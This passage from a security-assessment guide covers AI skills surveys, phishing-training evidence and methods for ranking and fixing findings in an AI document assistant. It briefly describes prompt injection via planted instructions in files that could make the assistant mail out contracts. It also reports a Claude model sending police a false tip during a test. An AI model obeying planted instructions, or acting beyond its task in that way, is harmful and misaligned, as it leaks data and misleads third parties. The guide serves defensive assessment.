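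The 41% figure is hard to apply to a deployment because "AI skills" covers two different abilities. When ISC2 asked which AI skills the profession needed, 42% of respondents chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, and 35% chose defending AI models from attack. A team could be excellent at using AI against threats and still be unable to test its own document assistant.

SANS surveyed 947 people in 2026 and found that 54% of organisations had an AI security policy. Only 38% gave comprehensive training in AI security, and nearly half of those limited it to the security team. According to SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 72% of respondents were security leaders and 56% were in North America. When SANS asked them to choose the bigger problem, 60% said their teams lacked the right skills and 40% said they had too few people. SANS sells training, so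 it has an interest in the first answer, and respondents could not say that the two problems were equally bad. Respondents also judged that gaps in capability had led to a breach at 27% of organisations, though investigators might have blamed something else.

*Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* is the best-designed survey of the group, but it doesn't cover the security of AI deployments. For this UK government report, the polling company Ipsos telephoned samples of organisations in 2024 and weighted the results to represent British businesses, charities and public bodies. The survey found that 49% of businesses lacked basic skills such as setting up a firewall or detecting malware, and 30% lacked advanced ones such as penetration testing. Public bodies did better, at 14% and 21%.

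These figures suggest that many companies should start with ordinary skills. Securing an open inference server takes someone who can set up a firewall and a login, and that person doesn't have to know machine learning. An assessor who lists only exotic AI tasks will miss the most common gaps, which are also the cheapest to close.

### The assessor's own expertise

The workshop reported by Musser and colleagues concluded that assessing weaknesses in AI takes different technical expertise from that of ordinary security staff. Musser and colleagues cautioned organisations against giving this work to existing security teams without extra training and resources.

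The warning predates ChatGPT and applies less to some parts of the work than others. A competent security team can check the servers, firewalls and credentials around a language model with little new training. The team is most likely to make mistakes when testing the model itself, because a tester who runs only ready-made attacks may wrongly conclude that the system is safe. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacks that specialists developed for that model worked far more often than existing ones.

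That comparison was between attacks. Published comparisons of several teams assessing the same AI deployment are scarce, so nobody can say how much two competent assessors typically differ. A company can get its own rough estimate by having two assessors work separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's weaknesses. If she finds half of all weaknesses, her 15 imply a total of:

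20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the assessors work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find, which is never quite true. Both assessors will probably notice a missing password and may miss a subtle weakness in the model, so the real total is likely to be higher than 30. The overlap is still useful, because a small one would show the company that its results depended heavily on whom it had hired. If only three weaknesses appeared on both lists, for example, the estimate would rise to 100.

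Most companies won't pay for two assessments, so they have to judge a single provider in advance. In the UK government's survey, 23% of businesses and 40% of charities that outsourced some of their security lacked confidence in judging whether providers gave value for money. A buyer can ask who will do the work, which AI systems they have tested and whether the provider can show an old report with the client's details removed. The buyer can also plant a few known weaknesses in a test system, such as a contract with a hidden instruction, and see which ones the provider finds.

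### Does awareness training change behaviour?

When an assessment finds a weakness among ordinary users, many companies send everyone on a course. The best evidence on whether this works comes from studies of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to click a link or give up a password. Organisations can send harmless imitations of these emails and count the clicks.

The trial with the strongest design found little benefit from phishing training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran an eight-month randomised experiment at a large healthcare organisation, sending ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who had taken it many months before. The researchers also tested training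 that appears as soon as someone falls for a simulated email. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the overall reduction in people falling for the emails at 1.7%.

Some evidence from the same trial favors training. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*. But very few completed one, and those who did may already have been more careful, because the trial randomized which lesson employees were offered, not who finished it.

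Another reply is that training has to be continuous. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility fell 52% within six to eight months in a workforce of more than 1,300 that received regular simulated attacks with immediate feedback. The whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained comparison group, and easier emails or better filters could explain some of the drop.

The study also found that about 70% of people who fell for one email did not do so again. Chance alone could produce this figure, so it does not establish that people learned from their mistake. Employees received about ten emails each, and if everyone had clicked on a random 7% of them, about 71% of those who clicked at all would have clicked only once. The study also found that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of successful attacks. This is more useful because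 it shows the company where to concentrate its effort.

The quality of the lesson seems to matter as well. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked saw a training page. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

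So the training may have backfired slightly, though this can't be established from the study because everyone who clicked also saw a page. Pages that explained the emotions or mental shortcuts an attacker exploits, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase. Pages that marked up the clues in the email made it somewhat worse.

Reporting deserves more attention than it usually gets. Only 5.6% of the university's simulated emails led to a report. But if 100 people receive the same email and each has a 5.6% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

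1 − (1 − 0.056)^100 ≈ 0.997

A security team can block an email for everyone after one early report. This advantage largely disappears with the document assistant, because a planted instruction may affect only one answer that one employee sees, and she is then the only person who can report it.

None of these studies tested behaviour around AI, such as whether staff stop pasting contracts into a public chatbot. Based on the phishing evidence, an assessor should measure behaviour before and after training rather than accept course attendance as proof that users will act safely. The company should also limit the damage one careless employee can do, because some people still click on phishing links even after good training.

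### Can AI models make up for scarce experts?

AI models can already do much of an assessor's searching. They sorted the CVE records for Maugeri's study, a job few companies would pay a person to do, and in Google DeepMind's 2026 tests they found prompt injections that worked against even the most robust model. Criminals use AI too. SC Media mentions a fully autonomous ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented. A company that has no specialists and refuses to test with AI may leave its vulnerabilities for attackers to find.

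Sceptics reply that finding possible flaws was only part of the experts' work. Someone also has to weed out invented findings like those discussed at the CVE Program's July forum. If a model reports 200 possible flaws and each takes 20 minutes to check, someone who can recognise an invented flaw has to spend about 67 hours on them. Better models can reduce this burden by demonstrating a flaw on a test copy. This works well for a login that anyone can bypass, because the model either gets in or doesn't, but less well for judging whether a leak would matter to the legal department.

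Surveys of security staff give mixed evidence. WICPA's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* (2026), an accountants' association article about another SANS survey, reports that 63% of practitioners had seen significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% over the same year. Use grew faster than reports of problems, so the tools may not have got worse. The figures also concern spotting attacks, not finding flaws.

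In a survey by ISC2 (2026), 62% of respondents did not believe that AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, while 26% said it had. Since people whose careers rest on those skills could be expected to defend them, their answers about their own working time are more informative. About 35% spent less time on hands-on work, 32% spent more and 33% saw no change. If AI had taken over most of the practical work, far more respondents should have reported spending less time on it.

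AI may also reduce the supply of future experts, because junior analysts have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI now does. SANS reports that AI is reducing the role of security analysts at 32% of organisations where roles have changed, but its chart describes the same 32% as roles whose tasks AI is changing, which need not mean fewer jobs. In the UK, the share of security job advertisements open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024. Employers advertised far fewer security jobs overall in 2024, so AI is only one possible cause.

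An AI model used as a tester also needs supervision. A Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip during an automated test. A company that gives a model its credentials and tells it to look for weaknesses has deployed another agent, and someone has to set the agent's limits and read its logs.

For these reasons, the assessor shouldn't count a model as a person when she marks the staff cover for each task. If the company uses a model to look for flaws in its orchestration software, she asks which staff can check what it reports. A company with one good security engineer gains a great deal, because the model can read every settings file overnight and leave the doubtful cases to the engineer. If nobody can check the results, the company can't tell which of the many reported flaws are real. The assessor can test this by planting five flaws in a test system and asking the model's usual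 operator to find them with its help. She counts how many of the five he reports and how many nonexistent flaws he tries to fix.

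## Ranking the findings and deciding what to fix first

By the end of testing, the assessor may have forty findings about the document assistant, ranging from an inference server that accepts requests from anyone to a security course that half the purchasing department missed. The company can perhaps deal with five of them this month, so she has to rank them and defend the ranking to a manager who would rather spend the money on something else.

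### Severity, predicted attacks and known attacks

For flaws in ordinary software, an assessor can check three published sources. The CVSS severity score depends on how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires beforehand and how much damage it could do. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited.

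These ratings often disagree. Censys counted 18 CVE records for Langflow from 2024 to 2026. Fourteen scored above 8.0 on CVSS, but only four were on CISA's list. CISA's list gives a company fewer flaws to treat as urgent, which makes it easier to act on, though it had grown to include at least six Langflow flaws by late August.

CISA's list is also incomplete. According to figures in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, CISA was the first to report exploitation of only 19 flaws in the first half of 2026, while the security companies Patchstack and CrowdSec were first for 70 and 64. In the same period, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days. A new flaw's absence from CISA's list is therefore weak evidence that it can wait, and the assessor should check other lists too.

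A low score can also mislead. Shodan's *CVE-2026-53442* describes a flaw in Jenkins, a program that many companies use to run their pipelines. Jenkins stored some secrets unencrypted, where users with a certain read permission could see them. The flaw scores 5.3 on CVSS, and its EPSS score rounds to zero. Most companies can reasonably fix it later. But it should rank much higher if every developer has that permission and one of the secrets is a permanent key to the live assistant.

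In June 2026, CISA told US federal agencies to patch according to real-world risk instead of CVSS scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). It ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September as part of this shift (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). Deadlines for exploited flaws can now be very short. On 27 October, agencies had two days left to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, although the extent of successful attacks was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

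None of these ratings covers a missing owner or skill, because each one rates a flaw in a product. The people who rate flaws in Langflow don't know who runs it at this company. CVSS scores depend on factors such as how an attacker reaches the flaw and whether they need an account. The assessor can therefore work out a score by hand for the missing password on the inference server, which an attacker can reach over a network without an account, but not for a missing patch owner.

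Spreadsheet programs usually put blank cells last when they sort a column, so an assessor who sorts her findings by CVSS score will mistakenly rank the missing owner, the unread alerts and the planted contract at the bottom because they have no score.

### Risk matrices and weighted totals

A risk matrix can be used to rank every kind of finding. The assessor and the stakeholders rate each finding from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and harm, then place it in a grid. This takes an afternoon, and the arguments over the ratings are often more useful than the grid. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) note in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* that Microsoft's risk assessment for AI systems uses scoring matrices.

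Multiplying likelihood by impact is less helpful, because a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) gets the same score as an unlikely disaster (1 × 5), and a likelihood of 4 doesn't mean twice the chance of a 2. A matrix also treats each finding separately, so an open document store and an unrestricted mail tool can each be rated moderate even though the combination is dangerous.

A weighted total gives each area a mark and a weight, then adds them up. The marks in this table are invented:

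| Area | Weight | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | 30% | 95 | 70 |
| Training records | 20% | 90 | 70 |
| Supplier checks | 20% | 90 | 70 |
| Server settings | 20% | 85 | 70 |
| Network access | 10% | 0 | 70 |
| **Total** | | **81.5** | **70** |

Company A has excellent paperwork and an inference server that anyone on the internet can use. It still gets a higher total score than Company B, which is mediocre at everything but has no open server. Giving network access more weight would help in this case, but a good network score could then outweigh a serious failure elsewhere. A better remedy is to fail the whole system on certain findings, whatever its total. The total can still show roughly how much work a company has done since last year.

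### Following the intruder's path

In attack-path analysis, the assessor writes down the steps an intruder would have to complete and marks which findings would help at each step. This takes longer than filling in a matrix, but it shows which findings an intruder could combine and which repairs would block several routes.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the company's inference server is open to the internet and runs a version with a known flaw. To steal the contracts that pass through it this year, an intruder must reach the server (probability 0.9), exploit the flaw once he gets there (0.6) and stay unnoticed long enough to copy the text (0.7). He has to manage all three, so the assessor multiplies the probabilities:

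0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378

The company is considering three repairs, each of which changes one number:

- Closing internet access cuts the chance of reaching the server to 0.05, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.021.
- Patching cuts the chance of exploiting it to 0.1, and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.063.
- Better monitoring cuts the chance of staying unnoticed to 0.2, and 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108.

Closing access leaves the least risk, so it looks like the best repair.

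Then someone points out that staff can reach the server from the office network, so an intruder with a stolen staff login could reach it too. The assessor gives this route a probability of 0.2 and assumes that it is independent of the internet route. The intruder now fails to reach the server only if both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92

If the company closes internet access, the chance of reaching the server is:

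1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24

She multiplies the three steps again for each repair:

| Repair | Reach | Exploit | Unnoticed | Total | Total without the stolen login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.386 | 0.378 |
| Close internet access | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.101 | 0.021 |
| Patch | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Better monitoring | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.108 |

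Patching is now the better repair. The stolen login barely changes the starting risk, because most intruders would have come in from the internet anyway, but it makes closing access far less effective. An assessor who overlooked this route would have chosen the wrong repair, even though their estimate of the total risk would have been almost right.

### What the decimals hide

Reporting these risks to three decimal places implies much more precision than the assessor has. If the probability of a stolen login is 0.1 instead of 0.2, closing access leaves a risk of 0.061 and patching leaves 0.064, which is almost the same risk, and nobody at the company knows which probability is closer to the truth. The total risk without repairs is just as uncertain. If the chance of exploiting the flaw could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, that total could be anything from 0.19 to 0.58.

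The multiplication also depends on assumptions that may be false. An intruder with a staff login looks like an employee, so he may go unnoticed more often than one who breaks in from the internet. Criminals who find the server closed may try harder to steal a login, and then the two routes aren't independent. The patch also removes only one known flaw, and the server may have others.

The calculation also leaves out cost and time. A network administrator can close internet access in ten minutes, while the patch may need two weeks of testing. The company should therefore close access today and patch as soon as it can. On these numbers, doing both reduces the total to 0.24 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.017.

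Patching and monitoring help against both routes, while closing internet access helps against only one. This conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. The assessor can find others like it by recalculating with high and low guesses and checking whether the ranking changes. If it does, she should report the repairs as roughly equal and let cost decide. If she reports only "0.101 against 0.064", a manager may mistake her guesses for measurements.

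Assessors also disagree about such numbers. Huang and colleagues object to an earlier method that combined attack paths with weights chosen by experts, because organisations that choose different weights get different results. An assessor can at least record each guess and who made it, so that the next assessor can challenge a figure such as 0.6 instead of starting again.

### Missing owners and missing skills

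The probabilities in the example depend partly on the process and expertise findings. The chance that an attacker exploits the server is 0.6 partly because nobody is responsible for installing patches. The chance that the attacker stays unnoticed is 0.7 partly because alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends and nobody on the security staff would recognise the signs of an attack on the assistant.

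Suppose the company installs the patch but doesn't appoint an owner. The chance of exploitation falls to 0.1. Two months later someone publishes another flaw, nobody installs the next patch, and the chance goes back to 0.6 for the remaining ten months. An intruder who arrives at a random time in the year faces an average of:

(2 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.6) / 12 ≈ 0.52

With both routes open, the total is then 0.92 × 0.52 × 0.7 ≈ 0.33, not much better than the 0.386 the company started with. An owner who installs each patch promptly would keep it near 0.064. Most of the benefit of patching therefore depends on fixing a finding that has no CVSS score.

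The same applies to skills, since new monitoring software will hardly move the 0.7 if nobody can interpret its alerts.

The assessor should list each missing owner or skill as a cause, next to the technical findings it explains. If nine programs are outdated because nobody is responsible for patching them, appointing someone belongs near the top of the list of fixes. She shouldn't add the missing owner to the calculation as a separate risk, because the 0.6 already includes it.

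### CORTEX, a weighted score for AI

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a weighted total for AI systems. They sort AI failures into 29 groups, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and insecure interfaces. Each group gets a likelihood (L) from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. It also gets an impact (I) of up to 5, based largely on expert judgement. A formula turns the two into a severity between 0 and 1:

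U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

The final score adds five features of the deployment, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C stands for the sensitivity of the setting, G for the level of regulation, T for technical exposure, E for public reach and R for the risk that remains after safeguards. A score of 0.85 or more is critical.

For a general-purpose public chatbot, the five deployment features add 0.438 to every group's score, so even a group with a likelihood of zero scores 0.438. The highest possible score is 0.770, which is too low for any finding to be rated critical. Because every score includes the same 0.438, the order of the findings depends only on L × I, and CORTEX ranks them exactly as a simple risk matrix would.

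Insecure interfaces, which include interfaces without a login, score 0.669, below the model's false answers at 0.705. That order may suit a company that worries mainly about embarrassing mistakes, but it would be a poor guide for one with an open inference server. Assessors can account for a missing owner by raising R, but raising it from the chatbot's 0.60 to 0.80, the top of the suggested range for unassigned ownership, adds 0.03 to every score and leaves the order unchanged.

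The curve in the severity formula flattens the scores of the worst risks, although Muhammad and colleagues intended it to amplify them. Raising L × I from 5 to 10 adds 0.087 to the final score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014.

Muhammad and colleagues tested CORTEX by simulation. They made small random changes to the inputs for five high-scoring and five low-scoring groups 1,000 times, and the scores hardly moved. A weighted sum changes little when its inputs change little, so this result is no evidence that the weaknesses that cause the most harm get high scores. They also report that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised one group's score by 0.02 to 0.03, but the formula would lower it by 0.0075. They describe sorting more than 1,200 incidents into the 29 groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624.

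The CORTEX paper acknowledges that incident databases miss many failures and that the impact ratings rely on judgement. CORTEX may be more useful for comparing deployments, where the five features do affect the scores. With the suggested values for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the scores run from 0.563 to 0.895. A hospital group could use CORTEX to decide which of its AI systems to assess first, though it would still need another method to rank the findings.

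### A rule based on the weakest control

Huang and colleagues' framework uses MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and countermeasures against them. An assessor scores each of up to 62 controls, such as access control or a tested incident response plan, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), based on named evidence. The framework does not use averages.

A program then calculates the strength of each countermeasure. It compares the score of the weakest mandatory control with that of the strongest alternative control and uses the lower one. If any core countermeasure against a technique has a strength of 0, the technique gets the highest feasibility level, 3, however strong the other countermeasures are. A missing login therefore still results in a 3, provided that whoever wrote the rules made the login a core countermeasure. The system's owner separately rates the impact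 of each technique from 0 to 3.

The program was tested more thoroughly than CORTEX. Huang and colleagues ran 302 formal checks on it, for example that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier, and it passed them all. These checks show that the calculation follows its rules, but not that the rules match what attackers can do.

They also applied the framework to five open-source AI projects, including the inference server vLLM. They scored only 15 of the 62 controls, because a public code repository contains little evidence of the others, and gave every technique an impact of 2. When they recalculated the scores as if up to eight controls were at full strength, the sum fell by 7% to 18%. The worst single score stayed at 6, the highest possible in this test, in all five projects, so a weighted total would have shown progress while hiding the remaining gaps.

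Deciding how strict to make the rules takes judgement. When Huang and colleagues treated every related control as mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible result before and after the improvements, so a company couldn't use that version to make decisions.

The program always gives the same result for the same scores, but two assessors may well score the same controls differently. When two assessors scored the same 15 controls for two of the projects, they agreed exactly on 60% of the scores and came within one level on 97%. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a control 0 and the other gave it a higher score, and a 0 can push a technique to the top level.

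The evidence was also weak for this purpose, because the assessors scored access control from the project's introductory file, security policy and documentation. A company could have all of these and still run its server without a login. If an assessor scored each control from her own tests instead, the weakest-control rule would be a sensible way to sort a long list of findings before she works out the paths for the most serious ones. Neither framework has a published test against real break-ins.

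### What moves owners to patch

Ranking flaws only helps if organisations fix them, and many are slow to do so. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, May 2026) cites figures from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, and the median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days. Heaton works for a technology advisory firm, but earlier research also found slow patching. NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* reports that in an average month between 2000 and 2018, 68% of organisations using the Apache web server were running it with known severe flaws.

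Censys's records of Cleo, a program for transferring files between companies, show that upgrades can speed up after a critical flaw is disclosed. Hinton reports that before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the returning Cleo servers upgraded each month. At that rate, it would take about three years for half of them to upgrade even once. After the flaw was disclosed, the rate rose to 38.4%. A second fix and reports that attackers were exploiting the software followed, and by January 2025, 63% had upgraded.

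The disclosure seems to have had a large effect before anyone reported attacks. Pogorelec links the change instead to CISA's listing of two critical flaws and to claims by the criminal group Cl0p that it had attacked Cleo users. These events came too close together to separate their effects, and Cleo is only one product. The figures also cover only servers that outsiders can see.

Owners of Jenkins servers, by contrast, upgraded 5% to 9% of them each month, and that rate changed little when new flaws became public. Steady upgrading is better than waiting for an alarm, but at that pace most servers are still on the old version a month after an urgent patch comes out. A company therefore needs both a regular upgrade schedule and a way to install urgent patches sooner.

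Some servers are never updated. For all four products that Censys followed, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in two and a half years. Pogorelec suggests that their owners have probably abandoned them. For other servers, there is no patch to install. Arakas et al. (2026) found at least six million internet-facing servers running software versions that no longer receive security updates. The report should recommend replacing such servers or switching them off.

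The Cleo figures suggest that an assessor should include any evidence of real attacks alongside a finding. "Attackers began using this flaw last week, and our server is reachable" is more likely to get a manager's attention than "CVSS 9.8".

### The report, the repairs and the retest

The report should open with a page for managers, listing the few repairs that matter most and any decision that only a manager can make. The detailed findings follow, each with its evidence, the path it belongs to, its likely effect and its cause. The list of repairs for the document assistant might include these:

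| Finding | Repair and deadline | Owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server answers strangers | Block outside access today; require a login within 7 days | Network administrator | Send a question from outside, over both IPv4 and IPv6 |
| Server software is out of date | Install the patch within 14 days; appoint a patch owner within 14 days | IT manager | Check the running version, then trace the next patch |
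| Planted file can make the assistant mail contracts | Restrict recipients within 3 days | Developer | Rerun the attacks that worked, then try new ones |
| Nobody reads weekend alerts | Start an on-call rota within 30 days | Security manager | Trigger a harmless alert on a Saturday night |

The company's own list names a person, rather than a department such as IT, as the owner of each repair, so that someone is responsible for explaining delays. The owner needs the authority and budget to make the repair, and should agree to the deadline before the assessor records it. A common mistake is to assign every repair to the security team, which may not be allowed to change the assistant.

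The deadline for fixing a flaw should depend on how attackers can reach it as well as on the flaw itself. If attackers are exploiting a flaw and outsiders can reach the server, the company should act within days. If the same flaw is on an isolated test machine, it can wait for the next routine update. When a full repair will take a while, the report should set an earlier deadline for a temporary measure, such as blocking access. The deadline for the full repair matters just as much, because temporary measures tend to become permanent.

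It can be reasonable for the company not to fix a finding, but a manager with the authority to accept the loss should sign the decision. The decision should also expire, because a risk accepted in January may no longer be acceptable in June if someone has published a working attack.

The assessor closes a finding only after a retest. A ticket marked "done" shows only that someone believes the repair is complete, which is about as strong as evidence from an interview. She repeats the original test from the same place, then tries a variation, such as using the server's other address or rewording a planted instruction. She also checks that the assistant still works for staff, because if the repair breaks it, someone will probably undo the repair within a week.

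Someone other than the person who made the repair should do the retest. The retest of a process finding may have to wait until the process runs again. For example, the assessor can't tell whether a new patch owner is doing the job until there is another patch to install.

The report should also list the events that call for a new assessment:

- a new model version, tool or source of documents
- a new group of users, or access from a new network
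- a change of vendor, or a new contract with the old one
- an incident or a near miss
- reports that attackers are exploiting software the assistant uses
- the departure of someone who was the only cover for a task.

Most of these call for a partial assessment. If the company connects the assistant to its calendar, the assessor can test the paths that run through the calendar and skip the supplier checks. The company should still schedule a full assessment, perhaps once a year, because small changes can add up to a different system even if none seems important enough to report.
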